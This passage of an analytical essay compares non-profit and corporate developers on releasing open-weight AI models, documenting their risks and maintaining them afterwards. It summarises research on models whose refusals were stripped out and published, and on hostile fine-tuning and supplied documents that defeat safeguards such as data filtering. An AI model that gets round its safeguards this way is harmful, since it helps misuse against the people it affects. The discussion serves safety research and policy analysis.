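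The signatories' interests vary widely. EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation signed the letter and joined the alliance. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) likewise argues that open tools give defenders more visibility and control. Nvidia, however, sells chips to people who run open models, and cloud companies rent them computers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, also signed the letter.

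An idealist and a chip maker can therefore make the same argument, and a reader can't infer either's motive from it. Nvidia's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but interests may affect which limits people mention. EleutherAI described a model it would not release, while neither the letter nor Nvidia's announcement gives a capability level at which developers should keep the weights private. A short policy statement may not be the place for such a limit, but a company that profits from wide use also has little commercial reason to propose one.

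### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, did not sign the open letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out the main objection to open release, which is that developers can't withdraw published weights and can do little to monitor their use or keep safeguards in place. The letter's signatories concede most of this.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had to deny that he wanted a ban on open weights to protect his company from competition. Anthropic says that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good and that it has never advocated banning open weights. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

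Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He presents this as a worry that tests should settle and offers no measurements. But the example shows why evidence from cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes fix a fault within hours, may not apply to other dangers.

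Defenders of open release often reply that the relevant question is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose that *n* people want to use a model for harm and a fraction *s* of them could get equally useful help elsewhere. Then

additional people whom the release helps = *n* × (1 − *s*).

If 1,000 people might misuse the model (*n*) and *s* is 0.95, the release helps only 50 of them. EleutherAI in effect argued that *s* was close to 1 for the most dangerous actors.

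Anthropic itself had used similar reasoning. In June 2026, it switched off two of its models worldwide after a US export-control order. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate because the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is a good objection to restricting Claude, it also has some force against restricting an open model that is no more capable than its rivals.

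Applying it to open weights has two problems. First, a closed model may have the same ability but refuse to use it for a stranger, so *s* should count only help that people with harmful aims can get. Second, Anthropic could switch its models off, which no developer can do to weights that others have downloaded.

Small increases in risk accumulate across releases. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase is 63%, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own release changed little. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs to compare a new release with a fixed baseline as well as with last month's models.

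Nvidia replies, less convincingly, that closed models also have the risks of open ones. This is true, but one kind can still be riskier than the other.

### What deepfake programmers accepted as their responsibility

These arguments come from organisations defending a policy in public. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, looked at how contributors to one project reasoned about harm. They interviewed 11 people who developed, moderated or used an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. The project had no corporate affiliation, though it accepted donations, and some of its users made deepfakes professionally.

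The danger was not hypothetical. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting women. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses. They accepted responsibility for what happened in their own forums, where they:

- stated that the software was for ethical uses only;
- refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornography;
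- banned people who asked for it.

Project members left the use of the software to the user's conscience. Several called it a tool, like paint or Photoshop, whose makers aren't to blame for what others do with it. Some also thought progress was inevitable and that people would use another project if theirs closed.

The leaders considered a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify deepfakes, but decided against restrictions because anyone could remove them from open code. One leader feared that a restriction would do more harm than good by driving users to a modified copy with no filter and no moderators. Others felt that forcing limits on users would invade users' computers.

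Another participant thought a filter would stop many people, because those who want pornography are often not programmers. A safeguard that experts can remove may still deter everyone else. However, Stability AI's experience with Stable Diffusion partly supports the leaders, since some users went back to an earlier model when the company filtered a new one.

Contributors also said that their licence left them no choice. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose and requires published modifications to carry the same terms. The leaders could no longer change the licence without the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But one of the leaders who complained about this had helped to choose the licence. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project" because fewer people would help for free, so freedom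 of use was a way to recruit volunteers as well as a principle.

Some open-source project leaders learned about misuse and did nothing. One sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the software. Although he had no money at stake, his wish to improve it gave him a reason to ignore misuse.

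Concern for its reputation made the project more cautious. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said the public statement on ethics was a response to such measures, and he adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would remove the login. Contributors also spoke sincerely about consent, but the project took some of its most visible precautions only because the two companies pressured it.

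Widder and colleagues chose this deepfake project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and its leaders helped write the recruitment message. Contributors to other projects may be less careful. A rival project linked directly to a pornographic site for technical support.

The study also distinguishes harms caused by faults in a program from harms caused by people using a working program for a bad purpose. Open code helps with faults because outsiders can find them and identify who wrote them. It doesn't help much with misuse, since there is no fault to fix and nobody can see what users are doing. The open letter's comparison between AI and open-source software is therefore more convincing for security flaws than for misuse.

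### Licences that forbid harmful uses

The deepfake project saw no way to control users after release, but BigScience tried to do so through BLOOM's responsible-use licence, which forbids uses such as defaming or harassing others. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff et al., 2020) had proposed such licences as a way to make ethical conditions legally enforceable. The licence let BigScience publish the weights while acting on its concern for people the model might harm.

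BLOOM's use restrictions keep it from counting as open source, and people who care about harassment can still object to them for that reason. Whoever writes a list of forbidden uses becomes a gatekeeper who decides what counts as harm. A developer who combines several models may also have to comply with several lists. According to Widder and colleagues, supporters of ethical source licences reply that freedom should extend to the people who write software, including a say in how others use their work.

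McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 (38%) had a licence. They report that 12.1% used a responsible-use licence and 61.5% an open-source one. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% is more than the share of all models that had any licence. About 79,000 models, less than 5% of the total, therefore had a responsible-use licence.

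McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, but the share may have fallen. They say their earlier work found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The two percentages may not cover the same set of models, so it is safer to conclude only that the number of such licences is growing.

The figures are also a poor measure of ethical concern among volunteers. McDuff and colleagues count the licences of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as responsible-use licences, and someone who modifies one of these models may keep the company's terms by default. Better evidence comes from a website where developers can generate custom licences. They created 308 in 14 months, most often for research use only, and clauses against deception and malware were among the most popular. Some developers want restrictions enough to seek them out, but 308 is very few compared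 with the hundreds of thousands of licensed models.

Adoption figures for responsible-use licences don't show whether users comply with the terms. McDuff and colleagues find that tools for tracking compliance are severely lacking. Software can detect that a program contains licensed code, but usually not what the program is for, and universities and small groups rarely have the staff to investigate. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public system for reporting violations, and hidden marks that would help trace a model or its output. Two of them helped propose responsible-use licences in 2020, which lends some credibility to their admission that developers can barely monitor compliance.

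A licence may influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous harasser, who is already prepared to break the law.

### Models that never refuse

Some people do the reverse of what BigScience did by taking a model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests, removing the refusals and publishing the result.

Their reasons can sound much like EleutherAI's. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a developer of software for removing refusals says AI models are tools for finding and processing information, like search engines. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable to ask, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. These are non-profit motives, based on freedom of use and distrust of gatekeepers.

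There are also practical reasons to release unrestricted models. NPR quotes security specialists who say these models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Hugging Face's trouble with models that refused to analyse an attack shows the need for them.

Estimates of how common these models are depend on the method of counting:

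- NPR reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. This covers only one way of removing refusals.
- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 with a machine-learning classifier, starting from a small set of labelled examples. People had downloaded some of them over a million times.

The larger figure is about 0.6% of the models that McDuff and colleagues counted in the same year. The number of models is uncertain because a classifier can wrongly include some and miss others. Download counts include automatic downloads, so the number of users is uncertain too. A small share isn't necessarily reassuring, because everyone who can copy a single capable model can use it.

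*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which drew on 8,608 model repositories, tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instructions. The modified models complied with substantially more of the requests than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% on average.

Neither study's count shows why people publish these models. The developer NPR interviewed makes the software, and the thousands who upload the results may not share his principles. Some may want attention, and others may be doing research. Whatever their reasons, they can't choose who uses their models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* notes that criminals increasingly build malicious services on such models, so a person who gives one away on principle may be supplying someone who profits from crime.

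### Does a non-profit motive predict caution?

On this evidence, the absence of a profit motive doesn't predict caution about release. Distrust of gatekeepers led EleutherAI to publish models up to a certain limit, and led another developer to help people remove safeguards altogether. Concern about harm led BigScience to restrict use. The deepfake project's leaders shared that concern but thought restrictions would be useless.

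Companies differ just as much. Meta and Google attach lists of forbidden uses to Llama and Gemma, while McDuff and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the model families without such lists. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about the risks of open weights, and each company's position suits its business.

These are individual cases, many chosen because they were prominent or unusual, so they can't show whether non-profit developers are cautious more or less often than companies. Researchers would need a record of which models each group delayed, restricted or withheld to make that comparison. Models that a developer quietly decided not to publish would be especially hard to count.

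The cases weaken the argument that contributors without a profit motive have no strong reason to hurry or keep quiet about risks. A belief in free access can be a strong reason to publish, and one leader wanted to improve a program enough to ignore misuse he had seen himself. Asking a project which model it would refuse to release, and who could penalize it for a bad decision, would be more informative than asking whether it seeks a profit. EleutherAI had an answer to the first question, and Google and GitHub were able to penalize the deepfake project.

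## How well different developers test and document risks

Model cards and technical reports describe the models that developers release, but nobody keeps a public list of the models they decided not to release. Researchers have counted how often these documents cover tests and risks across thousands of projects, and have compared companies with universities and non-profit groups.

### How rarely developers document risks

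Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined Hugging Face as it stood on 15 June 2024. Of its 700,072 repositories, 456,545 held models that were ready to use. Developers had documented some kind of evaluation for 15.9% of these models and risks or limitations for 2.2% (about 10,000 models). They had documented evaluation, risks and carbon emissions together for about one model in a thousand.

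Earlier researchers had found more risk documentation than Chakraborti and colleagues did. Some software fills in new model cards automatically, with phrases such as "More information needed" or a sentence telling users to be aware of the model's risks. Chakraborti and colleagues removed this text before counting. They also left out gated repositories, whose files are visible only to people who have been given access. Gating is a safety practice, so the count misses some developers who took that precaution.

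Individuals had published 87.6% of the models, and only 5.5% of the models had been used in an app, so the low figure doesn't mean that 98% of developers were careless. A student who trains a model to sort film reviews may have few risks to document. Documenting risks is also hard to do alone. Hugging Face's own research found that people considered the risk section the longest and most difficult part of the model card. Its guidelines divide the card between developers, specialists in social effects and managers, but a hobbyist has to do all three jobs.

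### Companies, universities and non-profits

To compare kinds of developer, Chakraborti and colleagues narrowed the data to 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (The abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) Developers of these models disclosed more than most, with evaluation documented for 23.2% of the models and risks for 7.9%. Requiring public training data excludes many of the best-known companies' main models.

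The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a project is related to the odds that its card documents risks while holding the other features constant. If *p* is the chance that a card documents risks and *b* is the coefficient for a feature, then

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

odds ratio = *e*^*b*.

An odds ratio of 1 means that a type of developer has the same odds as the comparison group. Chakraborti and colleagues don't name that group, but it seems to be accounts that declare no organisation type, which are mostly individuals. Their published coefficients give these ratios:

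| Type of developer | All 7,092 models | *p*-value | 789 leaderboard models | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.81 | .27 | 0.19 | .003 |
| University | 0.99 | .98 | 0.77 | .71 |
| Classroom | 1.86 | .45 | – | – |
| Non-profit | 1.70 | .02 | 0.25 | .17 |

Across all 7,092 models, no type of developer differs significantly from the comparison group. Non-profits come closest, with 70% higher odds of documenting risks. That would raise a 7.9% chance to 12.7%, but the *p*-value of .021 misses the .01 threshold the researchers had set.

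The comparison between non-profits and companies is more relevant to motive, but the paper doesn't test it. Non-profits' odds of documenting risks are about twice those of companies. Working back from the published coefficients and *p*-values, and treating the two estimates as independent, gives a *p*-value of about .013 for this difference, which also falls just short of the paper's threshold. This is weak evidence that non-profits document risks more often than companies do.

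The hint disappears among the 789 models that were also on a public leaderboard. Companies had 81% lower odds than the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. The estimate for non-profits is almost as low, but so imprecise that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.8. Neither set of results supports Chakraborti and colleagues' initial hypothesis that companies might document risks more thoroughly because they expect regulation and fear liability.

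These labels come from developers' profiles and describe organisations rather than motives. Hobbyists who build models purely for pleasure are probably in the comparison group.

Other features of a project predicted risk documentation better than the type of developer did. In the larger set, models with a documented evaluation had 2.5 times the odds of also having documented risks. If a model without a documented evaluation had a 6% chance, a similar model with one would have about a 14% chance. Larger teams documented risks more often, and developers who had published many models did so less often. Reporting carbon emissions was associated with almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, which Chakraborti and colleagues take as a sign of general ethical awareness. It could equally reflect diligence with forms, since developers who fill in one optional section of a template are likely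 to fill in the others.

### High scores and missing warnings

Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked language models by their average score on six tests, including school science questions, common-sense reasoning and mathematics. It received 7,173 complete submissions, 789 of which met Chakraborti and colleagues' requirements for open data.

Among those 789, developers of higher-scoring models documented risks less often. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks, which would reduce the average chance of 8.7% to about 4.3%.

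A high leaderboard score brings a developer attention, while few people read the risk section of a model's documentation. Developers who want recognition may therefore work on the score rather than the risk section, and may prefer not to list a model's weaknesses while it is gaining popularity. If so, competition for reputation can make even unpaid developers less careful.

The result is a long way from proving this, however. A high score is a poor measure of how much someone wants recognition, because a developer can get one by lightly modifying another team's strong model, and may assume that the original card already covers the risks. The number of times a developer submitted a model is arguably a better sign of competitiveness. Developers with more submissions tended to document risks more, though the association was not significant (*p* = .038). Leaderboard entrants as a whole also documented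 risks slightly more often than developers in the larger set (8.7% against 7.9%).

Only about 69 of the 789 models had documented risks, and the regression uses 24 features to explain them. That is about three cases per feature, whereas statisticians often want at least ten. Some of the regression's coefficients are very large and have *p*-values close to 1, a typical sign that a category contains too few models to estimate its effect.

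Developers with high scores may also want money, since Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a high rank impresses investors as well as users. To show that competing for reputation makes developers less careful, researchers would have to follow the same developers over time and see whether they document less once they start to compete.

### What developers of popular models document now

Documentation of the most popular models looked much better by January 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety. The most common safety topic was information security (288 models), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256) and harmful bias (183).

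The rise from 2.2% to 75.2% is mostly due to differences between the samples. Chakraborti and colleagues counted every usable model, including hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone downloaded. Chae and colleagues also searched for keywords, so a developer who wrote "we have not tested this model for bias" could get credit for mentioning bias. They found that safety sections often contain only general disclaimers, with no account of what the developer tested or under which conditions the safeguards failed.

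Chae and colleagues found that among the top 500 models, a model's developer predicted the amount of safety documentation better than its popularity did. Model cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Jones and colleagues found that popular models had better cards, but they compared the most and least popular models. Popularity may distinguish serious projects from abandoned ones but not explain the differences among serious projects.

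Only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues did not count Qwen's because Alibaba had published it on its website without referring to it in its model cards or licences. Meta's approach may be changing. Its Llama licences forbid a list of harmful uses, but Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released its new open model in August under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence with no such list.

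Cards reveal little about the precautions that matter most for open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* covers the technical reports and model cards of ten language model families released in 2025, each the most downloaded from its organisation. Its findings were:

- six mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section;
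- one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, reported tests in which the developer deliberately fine-tuned the model for harm;
- none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies for safety reasons.

The six model families whose reports mentioned safety data were Alibaba's Qwen3 and those of the American companies Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft. The reports from China's DeepSeek and Z.ai and South Korea's LG did not mention it. All nine companies seek profit, so a profit motive alone can't explain the difference. The tenth family came from a Chinese university group, GSAI-ML, and its report mentioned none of the precautions.

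The survey includes too few developers outside industry to compare companies with non-profits, but it does suggest that country or company habits affect how well developers test and document risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on regulation in several parts of the world, similarly finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

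### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Non-profit developers have also helped invent safety practices. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology still lacks that knowledge after someone tries to train it on the subject. Three of the ten researchers worked at EleutherAI and seven at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

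They couldn't responsibly test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, so they used a substitute. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons, such as how certain viruses mutate. The researchers filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on this kind of biology. A simple word search then approved every document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the main training data.
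2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 example documents, judged the ones that the search had flagged. It could approve harmless texts, such as an ordinary biology lesson.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a final phase with more specialised text. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final phase's data. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% of that phase's data.

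The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attack when the team fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

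The method does not stop a model from using a dangerous fact it never learned if someone pastes a textbook page into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Another technique, circuit breaking, helped against this by scrambling the model's processing of harmful material. But no defence the team tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Even 10,000 steps may be a low barrier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with the filtering study, notes that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training text could be harder. The filters also removed many harmless documents. The team deliberately kept the models weak, stopping training once they reached 50% on the public WMDP-Bio questions, where guessing would score 25%. A larger model might infer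 what the filter had removed.

Filtering data probably works better for some dangers than for others. It seems to suit technical subjects better than general tendencies such as toxicity, and it is hard to apply to hacking because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Researchers can't easily tell why results differ, because companies often don't disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering took. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, data and models, so others can check whether something in their work explains the difference.

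The study supports part of EleutherAI's old argument for openness, which was that some safety research needs full access to a model. It is weaker evidence about non-profit motives in general, because EleutherAI by then had paid staff and a government partner, and most volunteer groups have neither.

### Four releases on one checklist

The following table applies one checklist to releases by a non-profit, a group of public institutes, an American company and a Chinese company. The first two columns draw on the filtering paper and on Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for a Swiss public model released in July 2026. The companies' columns rely mainly on what *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found in their technical documents. The entry on Qwen3's limits comes from Chae and colleagues' keyword count, which covers Qwen models in general. A dash marks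 an item whose status is unknown.

| Practice | EleutherAI's filtered models | Apertus 1.5 8B | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering for safety | Yes, with code and methods published | Card mentions filters only for privacy and copyright | A paragraph | One to three sentences |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, on biology | WMDP listed, with results left to a later report | Yes, on versions fine-tuned for harm | – |
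| Tests of modified versions | Yes, up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning | None on the card | Yes, in a separate paper | No mention |
| Stated limits | Specific, such as the use of supplied documents | Short and general | – | Few safety terms on Qwen cards |
| Contact for reports | Researchers' email addresses | Email address and contact page | – | – |

EleutherAI's column is full because the team built these models to study filtering and tampering. Few people would choose them as assistants. Ai2 offers a better example of a non-profit's general-purpose model. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), covers a set of safety tests used during development and four more that the team held back, including WMDP and a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Held-back tests are useful because developers can't tune a model to pass them, even unintentionally. Ai2 also publishes its training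 data, so outsiders can check what the developers left in.

The choice of company changes the table just as much. Replacing gpt-oss with Google's Gemma 3 would remove the tests of modified versions, and replacing Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1 would remove the mention of safety filtering. Four releases can show what each kind of developer sometimes does, but they are too few to show what is usual.

The Apertus card covers privacy thoroughly but gives rather little detail on misuse. Swiss AI warns that the model's output may be inaccurate, inconsistent or biased, a warning that would apply to almost any language model. Users must accept a use policy and share their email address before they can download the weights. Requiring acceptance helps, because Chae and colleagues argue that policies are hard to enforce when nobody has agreed to them. But the model also has an Apache 2.0 licence, and in their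 view the broad rights this licence grants are incompatible with the policy's restrictions.

The Swiss developers also published the weights before the detailed results. They released the model on 24 July and promised a technical report within weeks, but the report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), didn't follow until October. Commercial rivalry is an unlikely reason for the delay. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre that helped release the model, that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' leading models. The team had probably run many of the tests by July but not finished writing them up, so people who downloaded the model that summer couldn't read the results.

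*Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for Meta's new open model, describes training the model to refuse harmful requests and to ask for confirmation before taking irreversible actions. It also covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Meta made the model by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes detailed pre-launch tests of a closed Meta model in the same family. Such tests may show roughly what the smaller model could have learned, but they can't replace tests on the open version, because a user with the weights can train away its refusals.

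### Published evidence and actual care

Documentation can differ from care in both directions. A team may test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or test nothing and copy a warning from another card. Suppose that a fraction *t* of developers test for risks, a fraction *d* of those who test publish the results, and a fraction *b* of those who don't test write a warning anyway. Then

share with documented risks = *t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × *b*.

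If companies test 60% of their models and publish results for 20% of those, while non-profits test 20% and publish results for 60% of those, both groups document risks for 12% of their models (taking *b* as zero). A researcher who counted model cards would find no difference between the groups, although the companies tested three times as often. This could realistically happen, because academics and non-profit researchers get credit for publishing, while a company's lawyers may see every admitted weakness as a liability. Lawyers may also insist on a disclaimer for an untested model, which would raise *b*.

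A well-documented model can still be unsafe. Ai2 published its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's results on prompts designed to make models ignore their safeguards. At three stages of training, the model scored between 19.3 and 23.4 out of 100, where higher is safer. Six models from other developers scored between 1.8 and 83.0. Ai2 deserves credit for publishing a poor result, but a school would still do better to choose one of the safer models.

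Chakraborti and colleagues didn't assess whether any risk section was adequate. Researchers could measure how careful developers are more directly by running the same tests on models from each kind of developer, or by asking developers for internal records of what they tested before release.

### Motive, money and model size

Non-profits that train their own models have much more money than hobbyists. Ai2 (2025) reports that it leads a project that received $152 million from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) cites Ai2's figures showing that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, from the start of training to evaluation. Few universities could afford that. When Ai2 runs more safety tests than a student does, its budget is as plausible an explanation as its charitable purpose.

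Chakraborti and colleagues held the size of the model, its training data and the team constant, which removes some of this problem. But they had no data on budgets, which can differ widely between teams of the same size. Model size also mattered in its own right, since developers of larger models on the leaderboard documented risks more often. Comparing a company's large model with a volunteer's small one would therefore favour the company.

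Some precautions take little compute compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 120 chip-days. Training Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about 57,000 chip-days, nearly 480 times as much. A larger dataset would take more compute to filter, but a developer with enough compute to train a large model almost certainly has enough to filter its data.

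The cost of testing modified versions is harder to estimate. One attack may cost tens of dollars, but a thorough test needs many variations and people who know which ones to try. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba could easily afford this, yet they describe no such tests in their reports on these models. The Apertus card includes none either, although its developers have a public purpose and a national supercomputer. The omissions are probably due to the lack of a common standard, which lets a developer leave out such tests and still look no worse than most of its peers. Lack of money and the profit motive are both poor explanations.

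## Who keeps open projects secure and repaired after release

Tests before release miss some faults, and someone has to deal with them later. Most of the evidence on who does this comes from open-source software. AI models depend on a lot of that software, but repairing a model differs from repairing a program.

### Repairing software and repairing models

When someone reports a flaw in a program, a maintainer checks that it is real, writes a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) and publishes a new version. Other projects that include the program then have to adopt the new version, and their users have to install it. For those users,

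share protected = share whose project adopts the patch × share of those who then update.

Even if a maintainer handles a patch perfectly, about half of users can remain exposed. If 80% of users depend on a project that adopts the patch and 60% of those users update, 48% are protected.

If a model gives dangerous advice, its developer usually can't find the responsible weights among billions and correct them like a faulty line of code. The developer can instead train the model further and publish a new version, withdraw the old one, or add a warning to the model card. None of these steps changes the copies people already have, and models that others fine-tuned from the old weights may keep the fault. Similarly, the publisher of a dataset can delete bad items from its own copy, but this doesn't change other people's copies or the models they have already trained on the data.

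### How little time contributors spend on security

The argument that volunteers neglect tedious work applies most directly to maintenance. In 2020 the Linux Foundation and Harvard University asked contributors to open-source software how they divided their time. They emailed people who worked on the most widely used projects and invited anyone else to take part. *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート(2020年度版)* (Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues, 2020), the official Japanese translation of the survey report, analyses answers from 1,196 people, 603 of whom completed the questionnaire.

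The Linux Foundation (2020) reported that survey respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contributing time on security issues, or about 14 minutes a week for someone who contributes ten hours. They wanted to spend only 0.06 percentage points more, which would add about 22 seconds.

These figures are less exact than they look. In *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation*, Cloutier (2021) tried to reproduce them from the survey data and couldn't. The Japanese translators noticed that the report's appendix gives 2.83% and 0.43 points instead, though both versions put the time below 3%. The question also covered only responding to security issues, so it left out the work of avoiding flaws by writing careful code.

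Many respondents disliked security work. Dark Reading's *Open Source Developers Still Not Interested in Secure Coding* (2020) quotes one who called it a "soul-withering chore". Lack of training may also have discouraged people, since 86.3% had formal training in software development but only 39.8% had it in developing secure software.

Just over half the respondents (51.65%) were paid for some of their open-source work, but both paid and unpaid contributors spent little time on security. Nagle and colleagues therefore doubted that paying contributors to focus on security would change much, except perhaps in small, understaffed projects. They recommended that funders pay for audits that come with ready-made fixes. Respondents had themselves asked for fixes from outside, free audits and security tools that are easy to add to a project's automatic tests.

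Volunteers who dislike routine security work can still respond to emergencies. In late 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that companies worldwide had built into their products. Zhou recounts in *Open Source Security* that Christian Grobmeier and a small team of maintainers worked through their holidays to fix it, though they were unpaid and had no customers to answer to.

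### Paid maintainers follow more security practices

In mid-2024, Tidelift (2024), a company that collects money from businesses and pays maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers. Paid maintainers were on average 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow the security and maintenance practices it asked about. Of all respondents, 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, including 44% who would have liked to be paid and 16% who would not.

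Tidelift published figures for ten of them:

| Practice | Paid | Unpaid | Gap in points | Paid maintainers more likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) | 76% | 68% | 8 | 12% |
| Static analysis (software that looks for flaws without running the code) | 75% | 59% | 16 | 27% |
| Fixes and advice for known flaws | 70% | 54% | 16 | 30% |
| A plan for receiving and disclosing reports of flaws | 66% | 43% | 23 | 53% |
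| Policy on keeping new versions compatible with old ones | 59% | 39% | 20 | 51% |
| Safe storage of passwords and keys | 58% | 39% | 19 | 49% |
| A build process that others can repeat and verify | 58% | 50% | 8 | 16% |
| Several reviewers for each change | 53% | 27% | 26 | 96% |
| Signed releases with a record of their origin | 50% | 28% | 22 | 79% |
| A process for managing the other software a project uses | 50% | 33% | 17 | 52% |

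The 55% headline figure overstates the difference for the most common practices. Paid maintainers were only 12% to 30% more likely to follow the practices on two-factor login, static analysis and fixes for known flaws. The ten increases in the table average 46%. DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* reports that the survey covered 16 practices, so if the 55% is a simple average, the other six must average about 69%.

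For the same gap, these percentage increases are larger when fewer unpaid maintainers follow the practice. An eight-point gap is a 12% increase for two-factor login, but it would be a 100% increase for a practice that 8% of unpaid and 16% of paid maintainers followed. Adding up each column shows that the average paid maintainer follows 6.2 of the ten practices and the average unpaid maintainer follows 4.4, which is still a substantial difference.

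Tidelift has a commercial reason to publish this result because its business is paying maintainers. About 40% of the sample received pay and 19% received income from Tidelift, so nearly half of the paid maintainers could be Tidelift's own partners. Tidelift's contracts require certain security measures, which may explain part of the gap between paid and unpaid maintainers. An employer who paid maintainers to add features might not get the same result.

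Paid maintainers may also have differed from unpaid ones before anyone paid them. *GitHub Sponsors* (Shimada, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,697 developers who had received donations through GitHub with 5,666 who had asked for them but received none. The sponsored developers were more active. If donors choose developers who are already active, a survey will show paid maintainers doing more even if the money changed nothing.

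Lack of time is the simplest explanation for the gap. According to DEVOPSdigest, 78% of the unpaid maintainers gave their projects ten hours a week or less. Pay matters mainly because it frees up time, which fits the earlier finding that being paid is associated with more effort than wanting money is.

A platform's rules can improve security practices as much as paying maintainers can. Tidelift's Grams reports in *Paid maintainers are significantly more likely to implement critical security practices* that the share of maintainers with two-factor login rose from 54% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, after GitHub had made it all but mandatory. The 17-point rise is twice the gap between paid and unpaid maintainers. The two surveys had different respondents, but GitHub's rules apply to volunteers too.

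Grams also reports that only 10% of maintainers had commissioned an outside security audit, but 47% had done so or would consider it if paid for the work. Saying they would consider an audit doesn't commit maintainers to one, and those who want to be paid have a reason to say that payment would work.

### Does funding go with better security?

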